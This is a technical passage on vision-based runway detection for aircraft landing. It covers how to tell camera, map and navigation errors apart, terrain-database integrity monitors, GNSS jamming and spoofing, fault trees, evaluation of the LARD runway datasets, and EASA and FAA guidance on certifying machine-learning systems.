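The reports are useful only if someone acts on them quickly. Turkish Airlines had a monitoring form, and a crew had filled it in correctly two days before the accident. An airline could set its system to automatically withdraw a runway's map after two or three matching reports and restore it only when an engineer has found the cause.

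## Working out whether the camera, the map or the navigation is wrong

If the detector finds the runway far from the position predicted from the map, the error may be in the detection, the map's runway data, or the aircraft's estimated position and orientation. One image is rarely enough to tell which, but different errors make the offset between detection and prediction change in different ways as the aircraft approaches.

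### How each fault changes with distance

A heading error moves the prediction by the same number of pixels at any distance. A sideways error in the aircraft's position or the stored runway moves it further as the aircraft gets closer. If α is the heading error in radians and s is the combined sideways error in metres, then at a distance d

offset ≈ f × (α + s ÷ d)

Multiplying by d ÷ f gives a straight line:

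offset × d ÷ f ≈ s + α × d

The software can fit this line to the offsets from many images. The slope is the heading error, and the value at zero distance is the sideways error. Suppose the offset in the example camera is 68 pixels at 5 km and 112 pixels at 2 km, which correspond to 46 m and 30 m at the runway. The 16 m difference over 3 km gives a heading error of 0.3°, and extending the line to zero distance gives a sideways error of 20 m.

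The fit assumes that the heading error stays the same for the 43 seconds it takes to fly those 3 km. If it drifts by 0.1°, the estimated sideways error changes by about 6 m. The method can therefore detect a 20 m sideways error, but it can detect a 5 m one only if the heading error is very stable.

The table shows how far several faults move the detection from the prediction, in pixels.

| Fault | 5 km | 2 km | 1 km |
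|---|---|---|---|
| Heading wrong by 0.5° | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Position or map wrong by 5 m sideways | 7 | 18 | 37 |
| Position or map wrong by 20 m sideways | 29 | 74 | 147 |
| Detector outlines a taxiway 200 m to one side | 294 | 735 | 1,471 |
| Detector outlines a road 1 km before the threshold (vertical offset) | 102 | 443 | Road out of view |

Many false detections don't move in the image as the runway should. When the aircraft turns by 1°, everything on the ground moves by about 128 pixels, but a smear on the lens stays in the same place. The road in the last row is fixed to the ground but isn't where the runway should be. An error in the aircraft's height would have to be 69 m at 5 km and 121 m at 2 km to explain the road's offset, so no constant height error fits.

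The taxiway is harder to rule out because its offset grows exactly as the offset from a 200 m position error would. Its width may distinguish it from the runway. A 25 m wide taxiway spans 92 pixels at 2 km, where the runway should span 184. If the detection is that narrow and lies where an AMDB shows a taxiway, the detector has probably picked the wrong strip.

Errors in distance along the approach change differently as the aircraft gets closer, depending on their cause. A stored width of 30 m for a 32 m runway makes the computed distance 312 m too short at 5 km but only 62 m too short at 1 km. Confusing the pavement end with a threshold 300 m further on leaves a difference of 300 m all the way in.

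### When two sources are not enough

A steady GNSS error and a uniformly shifted map produce the same offsets at every distance. The prediction depends only on the difference between the runway's stored position and the aircraft's estimated position, so a runway stored 20 m too far east has the same effect as an aircraft position 20 m too far west. Observing for longer or using a better camera doesn't help distinguish the two errors.

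The right third source depends on which of the others is in doubt. An ILS can confirm that the camera has found the real centreline, but it can't distinguish a GNSS error from a map error because, like the camera, it measures position relative to the real runway. To tell those errors apart, the system needs either a position that doesn't come from satellites or a runway position from a separate survey. Radio beacons that measure distance can reveal a GNSS error of a kilometre, but not one of 20 m. An inertial system drifts slowly, so it can show that the GNSS position has suddenly jumped. If other aircraft found the same offset at this runway on different days, the map is more likely to be wrong.

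The aircraft doesn't always need to know whether the map or the navigation is wrong to land. If the camera is tracking the right runway, neither error affects its guidance relative to the pavement, so the system can follow the camera and stop using GNSS to steer towards the stored coordinates. The distinction still matters if the aircraft has to go around, because the climb-out route and the terrain warnings may rely on GNSS.

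A practical order for the checks is:

1. Test whether the corners fit the surveyed shape. A poor fit points to the detection or the stored dimensions. A good fit doesn't clear the map, because a shift of the whole runway leaves no residual ("Testing whether the detection fits the surveyed runway").
2. Check that the detected object moves through the image as a fixed object at the runway's distance should.
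3. Fit the straight line to separate heading error from sideways error.
4. If a sideways error remains, compare the detection's width with the runway's, and look in the map for a taxiway or another runway at that offset.
5. If the detection passes, compare the GNSS position with a source that uses neither satellites nor the stored runway.

### Checking stored terrain in flight

Engineers at NASA and Ohio University worked on a similar problem in the early 2000s. They were developing displays that draw the terrain ahead of the aircraft from a stored model, and wanted to warn pilots if the model was wrong.

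The monitor that Uijt de Haag, Sayre and colleagues (2001), in *Flight Test Results of a Synthetic Vision Elevation Database Integrity Monitor*, describe uses two measurements. Differential GPS, which corrects satellite positions with data from a ground station, gives the aircraft's height above sea level. A radio altimeter gives its height above the ground. Subtracting one from the other gives the elevation of the ground below, and the software compares this with the terrain model:

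p = (GPS height − radio altimeter height) − stored terrain height

It then adds up the squared differences over 50 seconds, one per second, and divides by the square of the expected error σ:

T = Σ p² ÷ σ²

With the terrain models in the tests, σ was about 19 m, nearly all of it from the stored terrain. If nothing is wrong, T follows a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a limit of 96 for T. The smallest constant height error that the monitor would miss at most once in 10 million times is about 34 m, which the team considered large. A stricter limit on missed errors raises this smallest detectable error, although the paper states the opposite.

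A DC-3 carried the monitor on 14 approaches to Ohio University's airport in August 2000 and on 14 flight segments near Asheville, North Carolina, a month later. The team tried two terrain models with the same stated accuracy at each grid point, but with points about 90 m apart in one and 900 m apart in the other. T stayed below the limit of 96 throughout with the finer model but exceeded it at both airports with the coarser one, because the ground between widely spaced points differed from the interpolated height. An earlier comparison with an aerial survey had found no faults in the Asheville terrain data, so the team treated the alarms there as false. T also rose on curved approaches, because the radio altimeter measures at a slant when the aircraft banks.

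The terrain data had no known faults, so these flights tested only for false alarms, and the 34 m figure comes from theory. The theory also treats the 50 differences as independent, but successive differences often rely on the same grid points because a DC-3 on approach flies only about 50 m each second. Uijt de Haag, Sayre and colleagues later concluded in *Terrain database integrity monitoring for synthetic vision systems* (2005) that a downward-looking monitor was good enough to certify a terrain database as "essential". A landing system would probably belong at the more demanding flight-critical level.

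### Looking ahead with radar and lidar

A radio altimeter can reveal a sideways shift in the terrain model only over uneven ground, and it finds a fault only after the aircraft has flown over it. Young, Harrah and Uijt de Haag (2002), in *Real-Time Integrity Monitoring of Stored Geo-Spatial Data*, therefore used the weather radar that airliners already carry. Its beam also reflects from hills, and the ground behind a hill returns no echo. The software predicts these radar shadows from the terrain model and compares them with the ones the radar finds. In a test on data recorded by a Boeing 757 in Colorado, shifting the model 1 km sideways raised the average mismatch in the shadows' leading edges from about zero to 18 range steps of 150 m each.

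A larger flight test followed at Juneau, Alaska, where steep mountains surround the airport. Young, Uijt de Haag and Sayre (2003), in *Using X-band Weather Radar Measurements to Monitor the Integrity of Digital Elevation*, report 41 approaches by a King Air in September 2002. They took one scan from these flights and shifted the terrain model by known amounts. The monitor detected a 100 m shift across the flight path in 1.2 seconds, a 200 m vertical shift in 0.8 seconds and an 800 m shift along the path in 1.1 seconds. It was most sensitive to shifts across the path because the aircraft was flying parallel to the sides of a channel.

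The Juneau results are preliminary. The team had not yet worked out a detection limit that accounts for normal errors in the radar and the aircraft's orientation, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The method also needs terrain that casts shadows, and it worked less well at higher altitudes.

Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is far more precise. Campbell, Uijt de Haag and colleagues (2003), in *The Application of LiDAR to Synthetic Vision System Integrity*, tested the idea on survey data from Reno, Nevada, using the same limit of 96. Over smooth ground, a vertical error of 1 m put the result over the limit throughout the test, and a horizontal error of 2 m did so for much of it. The lidar took fifty measurements in a tenth of a second. The terrain model came from the same lidar data, which made the test easier to pass. Even so, the monitor gave false alarms over a suburb,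 and the team had to raise the expected error from 0.2 m to 4 m to stop them. They did not test it in fog, cloud, rain or snow, which weaken the laser and also obscure a camera's view.

### What carries over to runway data

The statistic T has the same form as the residual test, and a designer could apply it to the difference between the stored runway position and the one that the camera and GNSS measure. It would be difficult to determine how many of the measurements are independent. A camera running at 30 images per second takes 50 images in less than two seconds, and nearly all of them share the same heading and GNSS errors. Treating them as 50 independent measurements would make the result seem far more certain than it is.

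The terrain monitors can't check the runway's coordinates directly. An airport's surroundings are usually flat, so a shift of 20 m or even 100 m hardly changes the height of the ground below. But a designer can use trusted terrain data to check the navigation. A GNSS height that is 30 m off, perhaps because of a missing geoid undulation, would almost always raise T above the limit. Horizontal errors are harder to find. On ground with a steady 10% slope, the position would have to be 340 m off along the slope to cause a 34 m height difference. The check is therefore useful for detecting a false position kilometres away, but too coarse to detect the 26 m error at Kathmandu.

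The Reno false alarms illustrate a risk of using precise sensors. Official surveys allow a metre of error in a threshold position, which spans 7 pixels at 1 km. If the software tests the map against the camera's precision without allowing for normal survey errors, it will reject good data.

Young and colleagues also set out four possible outcomes when a monitor compares a sensor with a database: both are right, both are wrong in the same way, only the sensor is wrong, or only the database is wrong. Their monitor warns the pilot in the last two cases without distinguishing them, and it can't detect when both are wrong in the same way. To make that case less likely, they chose not to aim the radar using the terrain model, although doing so could have improved the monitoring. A designer who uses a map to aim a runway detector makes the opposite choice and should expect a weaker check.

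### When the satellite position is false

All of these monitors relied on an accurate satellite position, which is harder to count on now. Jamming drowns out GNSS signals, and spoofing replaces them with counterfeit ones. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported more than 430,000 incidents in 2024. It also cited an airline industry figure that interference was 193% higher in 2025 than in 2023 across regions including Eastern Europe and the Middle East. EASA listed 43 blocks of airspace as affected in the week to 25 November 2026, including those of Warsaw, Helsinki, Istanbul and Delhi. EASA ranks them by the quality of the positions that aircraft broadcast, which is an indirect sign of jamming.

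One false signal can disable several protections, including terrain-warning systems. These systems depend on GNSS for the aircraft's position, according to IATA, the airlines' trade association. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* describes how a false position makes the system look up the wrong terrain, so it may issue a pull-up warning when the aircraft is at a safe height. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026) begins with an aircraft that went around in April 2024 because of a ground-proximity alert, although it was cleared to land and was turning onto its final approach at 1,800 ft in clear weather.

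An industry workgroup on spoofing, whose findings ICAO circulated in 2024, reported that the warning system did not work correctly after interference, even when GPS had returned. The workgroup feared that crews were becoming used to false alerts. ICAO (2026) reports that some crews switch the system off, and also lists failures of systems that warn pilots about runways.

False satellite data can also affect the other sources used to check it. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, warns in *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* that bad GNSS data can override more robust sensors and disrupt ILS receivers. EASA lists errors in combined inertial and GNSS positions as a symptom of spoofing. A designer who wants to use the inertial system as a third source therefore has to take its output before GNSS corrects it. ICAO notes that crews on some aircraft can't deselect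 GNSS, so the designer also has to provide a way to disconnect it.

### Keeping the camera independent

If GNSS positions the search window, interference also disrupts camera-based detection when the aircraft needs it most. Suppose jamming starts ten minutes before the approach and the inertial system drifts by one nautical mile per hour. The position error is then about 310 m. If the software treats that as one standard deviation, the search window at 5 km has to extend about 1,400 pixels to each side. It then covers 70% of the image's width, so the map prior no longer excludes much.

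Spoofing is worse because nothing prompts the software to widen the window. A false position 1 km to one side moves the runway's predicted place in the image by 1,471 pixels at a distance of 5 km, so the 474-pixel window misses the runway completely. A detector searching the whole image would still find the runway, about that far from the predicted place.

Position checks on the detector's output can cause the same failure. Balduzzi and colleagues switched off their rough-position check for their flight tests. If the GNSS position were false, that check could withhold correct guidance even when the runway was clearly visible.

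At least one detection process should therefore search the whole image without GNSS input. The software can still use the map to name the runway and supply its dimensions. When GNSS returns after interference, the system should compare it with the camera and inertial data for a while before using it again, because some terrain-warning systems have stayed faulty long afterwards.

Adding cameras provides only limited independence if the same neural network processes all their images. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the FAA, analyse a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft straight on the runway after touchdown. It has three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each with its own processing unit. The neural network they consider had a mean squared error four to six times larger on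 night images than on images from other conditions. If all three units used that network, they would tend to be wrong at the same time at night, and a vote among them would not reveal the error.

Garmin Autoland, an emergency system that lands a light aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated, steers by GPS to a runway in its database and uses no runway camera. Near touchdown, it measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter. Comparing this with the GPS height can expose a vertical error, but no sensor locates the pavement, so a sideways error in the GPS position or the runway coordinates carries through to the touchdown point. The design avoids the camera's problems with fog and unfamiliar airports, but depends entirely on satellites and the database for sideways guidance.

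### Where database errors enter the fault tree

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Balduzzi and colleagues drew one for their landing system, starting with wrong guidance that comes without any warning. For this to happen, the guidance must be wrong and the function that should warn of the error must also fail.

The tree traces wrong guidance to two kinds of problem. The detector may fail to find the runway in successive images, leaving the software to extrapolate the aircraft's pose. Or the software may follow something steadily but calculate the wrong values from it. The second problem has three causes in the tree:

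- the system follows the wrong runway, for example because the crew selected it
- the system follows an object that is not a runway
- the database gives the wrong runway dimensions

A wrong stored width therefore causes false guidance even if the camera and the networks work perfectly. The developers attributed the distance and height errors at Vero Beach to this, and the system had no working monitor to warn of them.

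The tree is a simplified example without probabilities, and the only database fault it includes is wrong dimensions. It leaves out wrong slopes and wrong coordinates, and wrong coordinates could lead the system to choose the wrong runway. A designer using PnP would need to add branches for errors in corner positions, elevations and the coordinate system.

The need for both the guidance and the monitor to fail is reassuring only if they fail independently. If the guidance is wrong on 1 approach in 10,000 and the monitor independently misses 1 fault in 1,000, false guidance goes undetected on 1 approach in 10 million. But if 1% of the faults are map errors that also mislead the monitor, the rate is eleven times higher, about 1 in 900,000. Improving the monitor's hardware would barely change that figure.

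Balduzzi and colleagues also classify how severe the consequences are. Wrong guidance with a warning is a minor failure, whether a pilot or an autopilot is flying. Without a warning, it is major for a pilot who can see the runway, and catastrophic for a fully autonomous aircraft unless an independent monitor catches it. Losing the guidance is minor if the system announces it, but hazardous on an autonomous aircraft if it doesn't. If the guidance might be wrong, the system should therefore withdraw it and announce that it has done so.

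### Responding in the time available

The system has less time to diagnose a disagreement as the aircraft descends. On the example approach, the aircraft is 5.4 km from the threshold at a height of 300 m and has about 80 seconds before it reaches the ground. At 150 m it has about 40 seconds, and at 60 m about 16. Fitting the straight line takes tens of seconds, so the system can do it in the upper part of the approach but not near the end. The approach can continue if the system has explained the disagreement by 150 m, but it should end if a new one appears below 60 m.

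Going around has its own risks. ICAO lists go-arounds in unexpected positions among the effects of GNSS interference, and a crew may have to climb away without reliable terrain warnings. The go-around route should not depend on the source the system has just rejected, so the crew may need to follow headings from air traffic control. An early alert gives them time to arrange this.

Dropping a source can also make the camera guidance unusable. Without a trusted orientation, PnP has to find all six numbers from the corners, and the protection levels may then exceed the alert limits. If they do, the system has to give up the camera guidance as well. "Continue on camera" in the table below therefore applies only while the protection levels are within the alert limits. It also assumes that the crew or another approved system will complete the landing. Daedalean's guidance, for instance, stops 0.3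 nautical miles from the threshold, where the example aircraft is about 45 m up.

The heights suit the example approach, and a designer would need to adjust them for the aircraft's speed, the crew's role and the surrounding terrain.

| Finding | Above 300 m | 300 to 150 m | 150 to 60 m | Below 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No runway in the search window | Widen the window, then search the whole image | Search the whole image; alert if that finds nothing | Go around unless the crew can see the runway and take over | Go around unless the crew can see the runway and take over |
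| Corners do not fit the surveyed shape | Reject those images and continue | Alert if the misfit persists | Drop the camera; go around if no other approved guidance is available | Go around |
| Constant pixel offset, so heading is suspect | Widen the window and continue | Drop the heading source; continue on camera | Continue on camera if the cause is already clear; otherwise go around | Go around if the offset is new |
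| Offset grows and matches a mapped taxiway or another runway | Widen the window to include the intended runway | Drop the detection, search again and alert | Go around | Go around |
| Offset grows, but the detection passes every other check | Widen the window and alert | Drop GNSS guidance; continue on camera | Continue on camera if the system dropped GNSS earlier; otherwise go around | Go around if the offset is new |
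| Camera height disagrees with radio altimeter and terrain | Alert; check the stored width and slope | Drop camera distance and height | Go around if no other approved height guidance is available | Go around |
| Signs of jamming or spoofing | Drop GNSS, search the whole image and alert | Drop GNSS; continue on camera if the runway's identity is certain | Continue on camera if it was already following the right runway; otherwise go around | Go around if the camera guidance used GNSS |

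## Testing whether a map reduces dependence on the training airports

A runway detector can use a map to determine where to look, which runway it has found and how large that runway is, instead of having to learn these from its training images. But a map can't help the network recognise a runway that has unusual markings or concrete of an unfamiliar colour, or one seen in low sun or snow. How much a map reduces dependence on the training airports therefore depends on the kind of mistakes the network makes at unfamiliar ones.

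### Fewer false detections, but the same misses

At 5 km in the running example, the search window covers just over 1% of the image. Suppose that at airports it wasn't trained on, a detector reports a false runway in 12% of images and misses the real one in 8%. If the false detections were spread evenly across the image, only about 1 image in 780 would have one inside the window.

In practice, false detections are less evenly spread, because taxiways resemble runways and lie next to them. A taxiway 200 m to one side appears 294 pixels from the runway, and the window extends 237 pixels to each side of the predicted centreline. The middle of the taxiway therefore falls inside the window if the prediction is off by more than 57 pixels towards it. With a standard error of 66 pixels, this happens on about one approach in five.

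Using the map to narrow the search to a window doesn't help the network detect the runways it misses. The pixels inside the window are the same with or without a map, so a network that doesn't respond to faded paint or unfamiliar asphalt still won't. The miss rate could rise slightly, from 8% to about 8.5%, because a large prediction error would leave part of the runway outside the window in about 0.5% of cases.

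If the network responds to the runway but with low confidence, a map can reduce misses indirectly by making a lower confidence limit practical. For example, a lower limit might cut misses to 5% but produce two false detections per image. If these were spread evenly across the image, only about 2% of images would have one inside the window. Cropping to the window also preserves detail. Software can get the same resolution without a map by cutting the whole image into tiles, but it would need at least 108 tiles of the window's size and far more computing time.

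Results from LARD 2.0 suggest that a map is better suited than a network to choosing the right runway. The dataset counts a runway as a target only if the aircraft's position and orientation are within set limits for landing on it, and the network has to infer this from the image. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on target runways, and another also on runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside the limits. They scored both from 0 to 100, counting a detection as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. On target runways, the first detector scored 96.7 and the second scored 87.0.

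The broader detector was at least as good at detecting runways. It found 95% of those slightly outside the limits, compared with 57% for the other detector, but the scoring method counted these as false detections. A system with a map could use the broader detector and calculate which runway the aircraft is lined up with.

### How LARD and LARD 2.0 obtain their labels

Ducoffe and colleagues knew of no open database of runway corners when they built LARD, so they projected manually annotated coordinates into the synthetic pictures. The training set has 14,433 pictures of 32 runways at 16 airports, or about 451 per runway. The test set has 2,221 synthetic pictures from 40 other airports and 103 frames from videos of real landings. The videos came without camera or position data, so the team marked the corners directly on those frames.

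Bougacha and colleagues placed a virtual camera above each threshold, looking straight down, to correct the open coordinates they used for LARD 2.0. They discarded views in which the runway or its markings were not visible. A detector trained on 500 hand-labelled views then located the stripes painted at the threshold, and the team took the two corners at the base of the stripes as the runway's corners. They knew the camera's exact position, so the software could convert those pixels into latitude and longitude.

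These coordinates match the picture but may not match the ground. If a satellite image is 5 m out of place, the corrected coordinates are also 5 m out, even though the labels lie exactly on the runway in the picture.

The labelled width may also differ from the published width. If the stripes stopped 3 m short of each edge of the 50 m example runway, the labels would be 44 m apart. A system that learned from those labels but used the published width would overestimate distance by 14%. A smaller mismatch, such as 1 m in a 45 m width, could explain why Theau and Ducoffe found a median position error of 2.2% even with labelled corners.

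LARD 2.0 also leaves out much of what makes an airport unfamiliar, even though its test airports are new to the detector. It includes only good weather and runways with threshold stripes. Bougacha and colleagues started with the world's 300 busiest airports and removed 40 because their satellite images were too poor.

### The nearest evidence

The LARD studies by Bougacha and colleagues, Zouzou and colleagues, and Theau and Ducoffe give some idea of how much a map could help, though none of them compares the same detector with and without a map to guide its search.

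Zouzou and colleagues trained two small detectors on LARD's training set, holding back a fifth of its pictures. The detectors scored 99.5 and 99.0 on the held-back pictures, which probably came from the same 16 airports, and 96.9 and 98.1 on the test set. The drop of about one to three points is only a rough estimate of the effect of unfamiliar airports, because the test set also contains real frames. On clear pictures of well-marked runways, a map could raise these scores only slightly.

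The same detectors' scores fell to 0.8 and 1.3 when their boxes also had to contain the whole runway, as the corner-finding stage requires. Enlarging the boxes by an average of 7 to 12 pixels per side, depending on the detector and method, raised the scores to between 53 and 57. A crop placed using a map could fix the same fault. For a fair comparison, the detector without a map should therefore also use enlarged boxes. Otherwise, the map could appear responsible for a gain that doesn't require one.

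Theau and Ducoffe used runway coordinates to compute position but not to guide the search for the runway. Their software took the most confident detection in each image. With one of their two solvers, the median position error was 6.8% of the distance but the mean was 58.6%, because some images had very large errors. They attribute these to severe errors in the predicted corners. Some might also come from detecting a neighbouring runway, since many airports in LARD 2.0 have several, and a map could help reject those detections.

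Monninger and colleagues found that a correct map improved the score of a neural network for driving cars, but a map of the wrong place made the score worse than having no map. The size of the effect may differ for runway detection, because the target is simpler and the map is better.

### An experiment with and without the map

An experimenter could measure the benefit by dividing the airports in half, training one detector on each half, and testing both on new pictures from every airport. Only one of the detectors would have trained on any given airport, so the result wouldn't depend on which half had the easier runways. With LARD 2.0's existing split, each half would have about 130 airports.

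Each detector would run in four versions, with the same trained network in all of them.

| Version | What the detector receives | Use of the map | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | The image, shrunk to fit the network | None | Baseline |
| Whole image with rejection | The same shrunken image | Rejects detections outside the window | Benefit of excluding the rest of the image |
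| Tiles | The whole image in overlapping tiles at full resolution | None | Benefit of resolution alone |
| Map crop | The search window at full resolution | Places the crop | Benefit of the map beyond resolution |

A network that takes the map as an extra input needs separate training. The experimenter should compare it with a network trained the same way but with the map layer always blank, and repeat the training several times, because two training runs can differ by chance.

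The navigation errors have to be realistic. In the running example, the experimenter would draw a heading error with a standard deviation of 0.5° and a sideways error of 10 m once for each approach, and keep both nearly constant until landing. Drawing new errors for every image would let the system average them away, which it can't do in flight.

The LARD 2.0 pictures don't suit this test because they are separate random views, ten in each of three distance bands for every runway, but the software that generates them also accepts recorded flight paths. The pictures would also need more pixels. At their current width of 1,024 pixels and the 60° field of view in the paper's sample settings, a 50 m wide runway 6 km away spans 7 pixels, compared with 61 in the example camera. A final test should use real flights with a calibrated camera and a recorded position. LARD's real frames lack both, so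 software can't predict where the runway should appear in them.

The experimenter should then corrupt the map with errors that have occurred in practice. Moving the stored threshold 99 m along the runway, the distance by which Lexington's runway moved, shifts its predicted position in the image by only 8 pixels at 5 km. Moving it 300 m further from the aircraft shifts it by 23 pixels. The search window would still contain the runway in most cases, so a test that only counted detections would show almost no harm. The test should therefore measure the error in the computed position, where these map errors matter. It should also include a missing runway and a false GNSS position 1 km to one side, to check whether the system recovers when the window is in the wrong place. The experimenter should report the results for each error separately, because an average would depend on how often each one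 occurs, and reliable figures for that are scarce.

The experimenter also has to count different mistakes separately:

- a miss, when the intended runway is visible but the system accepts no detection
- a false detection, when the system accepts something that isn't a runway
- a wrong-runway choice, when the system accepts a real runway but gives it the wrong name

The invented results below show why. The gap is the difference between unfamiliar and familiar airports, in percentage points.

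| Mistake | Familiar, no map | Unfamiliar, no map | Gap, no map | Familiar, map | Unfamiliar, map | Gap, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | 2% | 8% | 6 | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6 |
| False detection | 4% | 12% | 8 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1 |
| Wrong runway | 2% | 4% | 2 | 1% | 1% | 0 |

The gap in misses between the training airports and unfamiliar ones is still 6 points, so the network recognises unfamiliar runways no better than before, even though the total at unfamiliar airports falls from 24% to 11%. The gap matters more than the total for this question, because a map that removed the same number of mistakes at every airport would be useful without reducing dependence on the training airports.

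The experimenter should treat each airport, not each image, as one result, because pictures of the same runway tend to succeed or fail together. Even 130 unfamiliar airports leave considerable uncertainty. If the detector failed badly at 6 of them, the true failure rate could be from about 2% to 10%. Comparing the detector with and without the map at the same airports gives a clearer answer. If the map reduced mistakes at 12 airports and increased them at 3, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen about 3.5% of the time if the map had no effect.

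### When labels and the in-flight map share an error

If the same database supplies the training labels, the test labels and the in-flight map, a single error can pass every check. For example, a developer might treat the database's runway ends as landing thresholds. On a runway with a threshold displaced by 300 m, the labels would mark the start of the pavement but still look right in the pictures, because they would lie on a real edge.

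The network would learn to find the start of the pavement, and it would score well at unfamiliar airports because the test labels contain the same mistake. In flight, the detected corners would match the map prediction and leave no residual. The system would then guide the aircraft 16 m too low, as in the earlier example of a displaced threshold.

Learning from shifted labels is worse than using a shifted map. If the database shifts every corner by s but the detector finds the real corners, camera guidance remains correct ("Testing whether the detection fits the surveyed runway"). A detector that learned from shifted labels instead reports where X + s would appear, where X is a corner's true position. PnP then returns the aircraft's true position, t, and the position relative to the stored runway is

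t − (X + s) = t − X − s

Guidance is now wrong by s. The camera agrees with GNSS, so comparing the two does not reveal the error. The fit is perfect even if s differs from corner to corner, so the residual test also misses errors it might have caught with correct labels.

A network can only learn an error that looks the same at many airports, such as using the wrong end point or the wrong edge. It could not learn a datum error that moves every runway a few metres north, because the shift would be sideways on some runways and lengthways on others. A mistake at one airport, such as the 26 m error at Kathmandu, is also unlikely to carry over to others. A detector trained elsewhere would find the real runway, and at 5 km its result would be 38 pixels from the faulty label. The test would count this as a detector error, so engineers should look at the picture before concluding that the network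 is wrong. But if the faulty runway were in the training set, hundreds of pictures of it might be enough for the network to memorise the error.

The remedy is to label some test pictures without the database. Ducoffe and colleagues' method of marking corners directly on real frames does this, provided the labeler knows how a displaced threshold is marked. A few runways with displaced thresholds would be enough to reveal the mistake in the example, because the start of the pavement and the threshold are tens of pixels apart at 2 km. These labels can't be used to check the stored coordinates, so some test runways also need a separate survey.

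### Dependence on well-surveyed airports

If survey quality varies between regions, a map could replace a detector's dependence on its training airports with dependence on well-surveyed ones. ICAO's accuracy figures specify how accurate the data should be, so they don't show whether its actual quality varies. The mistakes at Kathmandu show that official data can be wrong, but one case is not enough to compare regions.

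The evidence for uneven coverage is better. Skywise's full airport maps favour the largest and busiest airports. Bougacha and colleagues found that even among the world's 300 busiest airports, 13% had unusable satellite images. Poor imagery makes it harder both to label training pictures and to check official coordinates. Some airports could therefore be at a disadvantage in both, and testing on a benchmark that leaves them out wouldn't reveal this.

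A larger map error matters most near the runway. If the standard deviation of the map's sideways error were 50 m instead of 5 m, the fixed margins in the running example would cut off part of the runway on about 4% of approaches at 5 km and 41% at 1 km. A wider window would prevent this but let in more false detections, so the map would be least useful where the survey was poor.

An auditor could measure regional differences in threshold accuracy by comparing official thresholds with independent measurements, such as new surveys or positions averaged over many landings. The auditor would need about 280 runways in each region to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one where 1% of thresholds are seriously wrong and one where 5% are. The experiment with and without the map should also report its results by region and data source. If the map helps only where its coordinates are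 accurate, the operator could restrict the system to runways whose data has passed an independent check.

### What EASA and FAA ask for

EASA has not finished writing its rules for AI. It drafted its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act and published it in November 2025. In September 2026, EASA had still not responded to the public comments on the proposal, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

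In the meantime, applicants can use EASA's Concept Paper, which gives guidance on machine learning. Issue 02 dates from March 2024. EASA (2026) consulted on a draft of Issue 03 until 12 August 2026. The draft adds further AI techniques and systems that may operate without a person present.

Issue 02 asks applicants to set quality requirements for all data used in training, testing and verification. These cover the data's origin, accuracy, resolution, labelling, protection from corruption and relevance to the intended use. The starting point is ED-76A, the European version of the processing standard DO-200B (see "Choosing runway and terrain data"). If applicants generate the labels from a runway database, its accuracy therefore becomes part of the evidence for the network. An applicant who buys the data may start detailed records after the original survey, but has to explain how the data was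 managed before then.

The guidance also calls for an assessment of how independent the training, validation and test sets are, with stricter separation for more critical systems. Two sets with no airport in common can still get their labels from the same faulty database, so a designer should also require that some test labels come from a source other than the in-flight map. Issue 02 also requires applicants to define the conditions in which the network will operate. Map accuracy and age could be among those conditions, so that the system would not use a runway whose data fell outside the tested range.

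In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested asking how applicants selected, labelled and protected their data, and whether it represents real operations. It also argued that an AI tool needs qualification if a safety-related activity relies on its output without an independent check. By that principle, a developer who used a neural network to locate runway corners for labels, as Bougacha and colleagues did, would have to verify those corners independently or qualify the tool.

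*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) reports that existing standards, including DO-200B, are insufficient for AI-based systems because they assume developers work from written requirements rather than data. Approving a database supplier is therefore not enough to show that a network uses the database safely.

The FAA's approach is less specific. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) states that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a route to certification early in development. Before collecting data, a designer should use those discussions to agree with the FAA on the held-out airports, the map errors to test and the source of the labels.

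Two research reports from 2026 describe ways to build the evidence, but neither is a rule. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* evaluates current verification methods. Paul and colleagues break a safety argument into premises, each with its own evidence, and acknowledge that the approach needs more work to be robust and practical. For a detector that uses a map, one premise would be that the map's errors are independent of the labels' errors.

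EASA's first rules will probably not cover a fully autonomous landing. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it will initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be, and Balduzzi and colleagues class undetected false guidance on an autonomous aircraft as catastrophic. EASA also proposes to prohibit networks from learning in service. Updating a map is not learning, but a new edition every 28 days can still change the output of a network that takes the map as an input. The tests should therefore include several editions of the map, and the operator should repeat a fixed set of tests before releasing each new edition.
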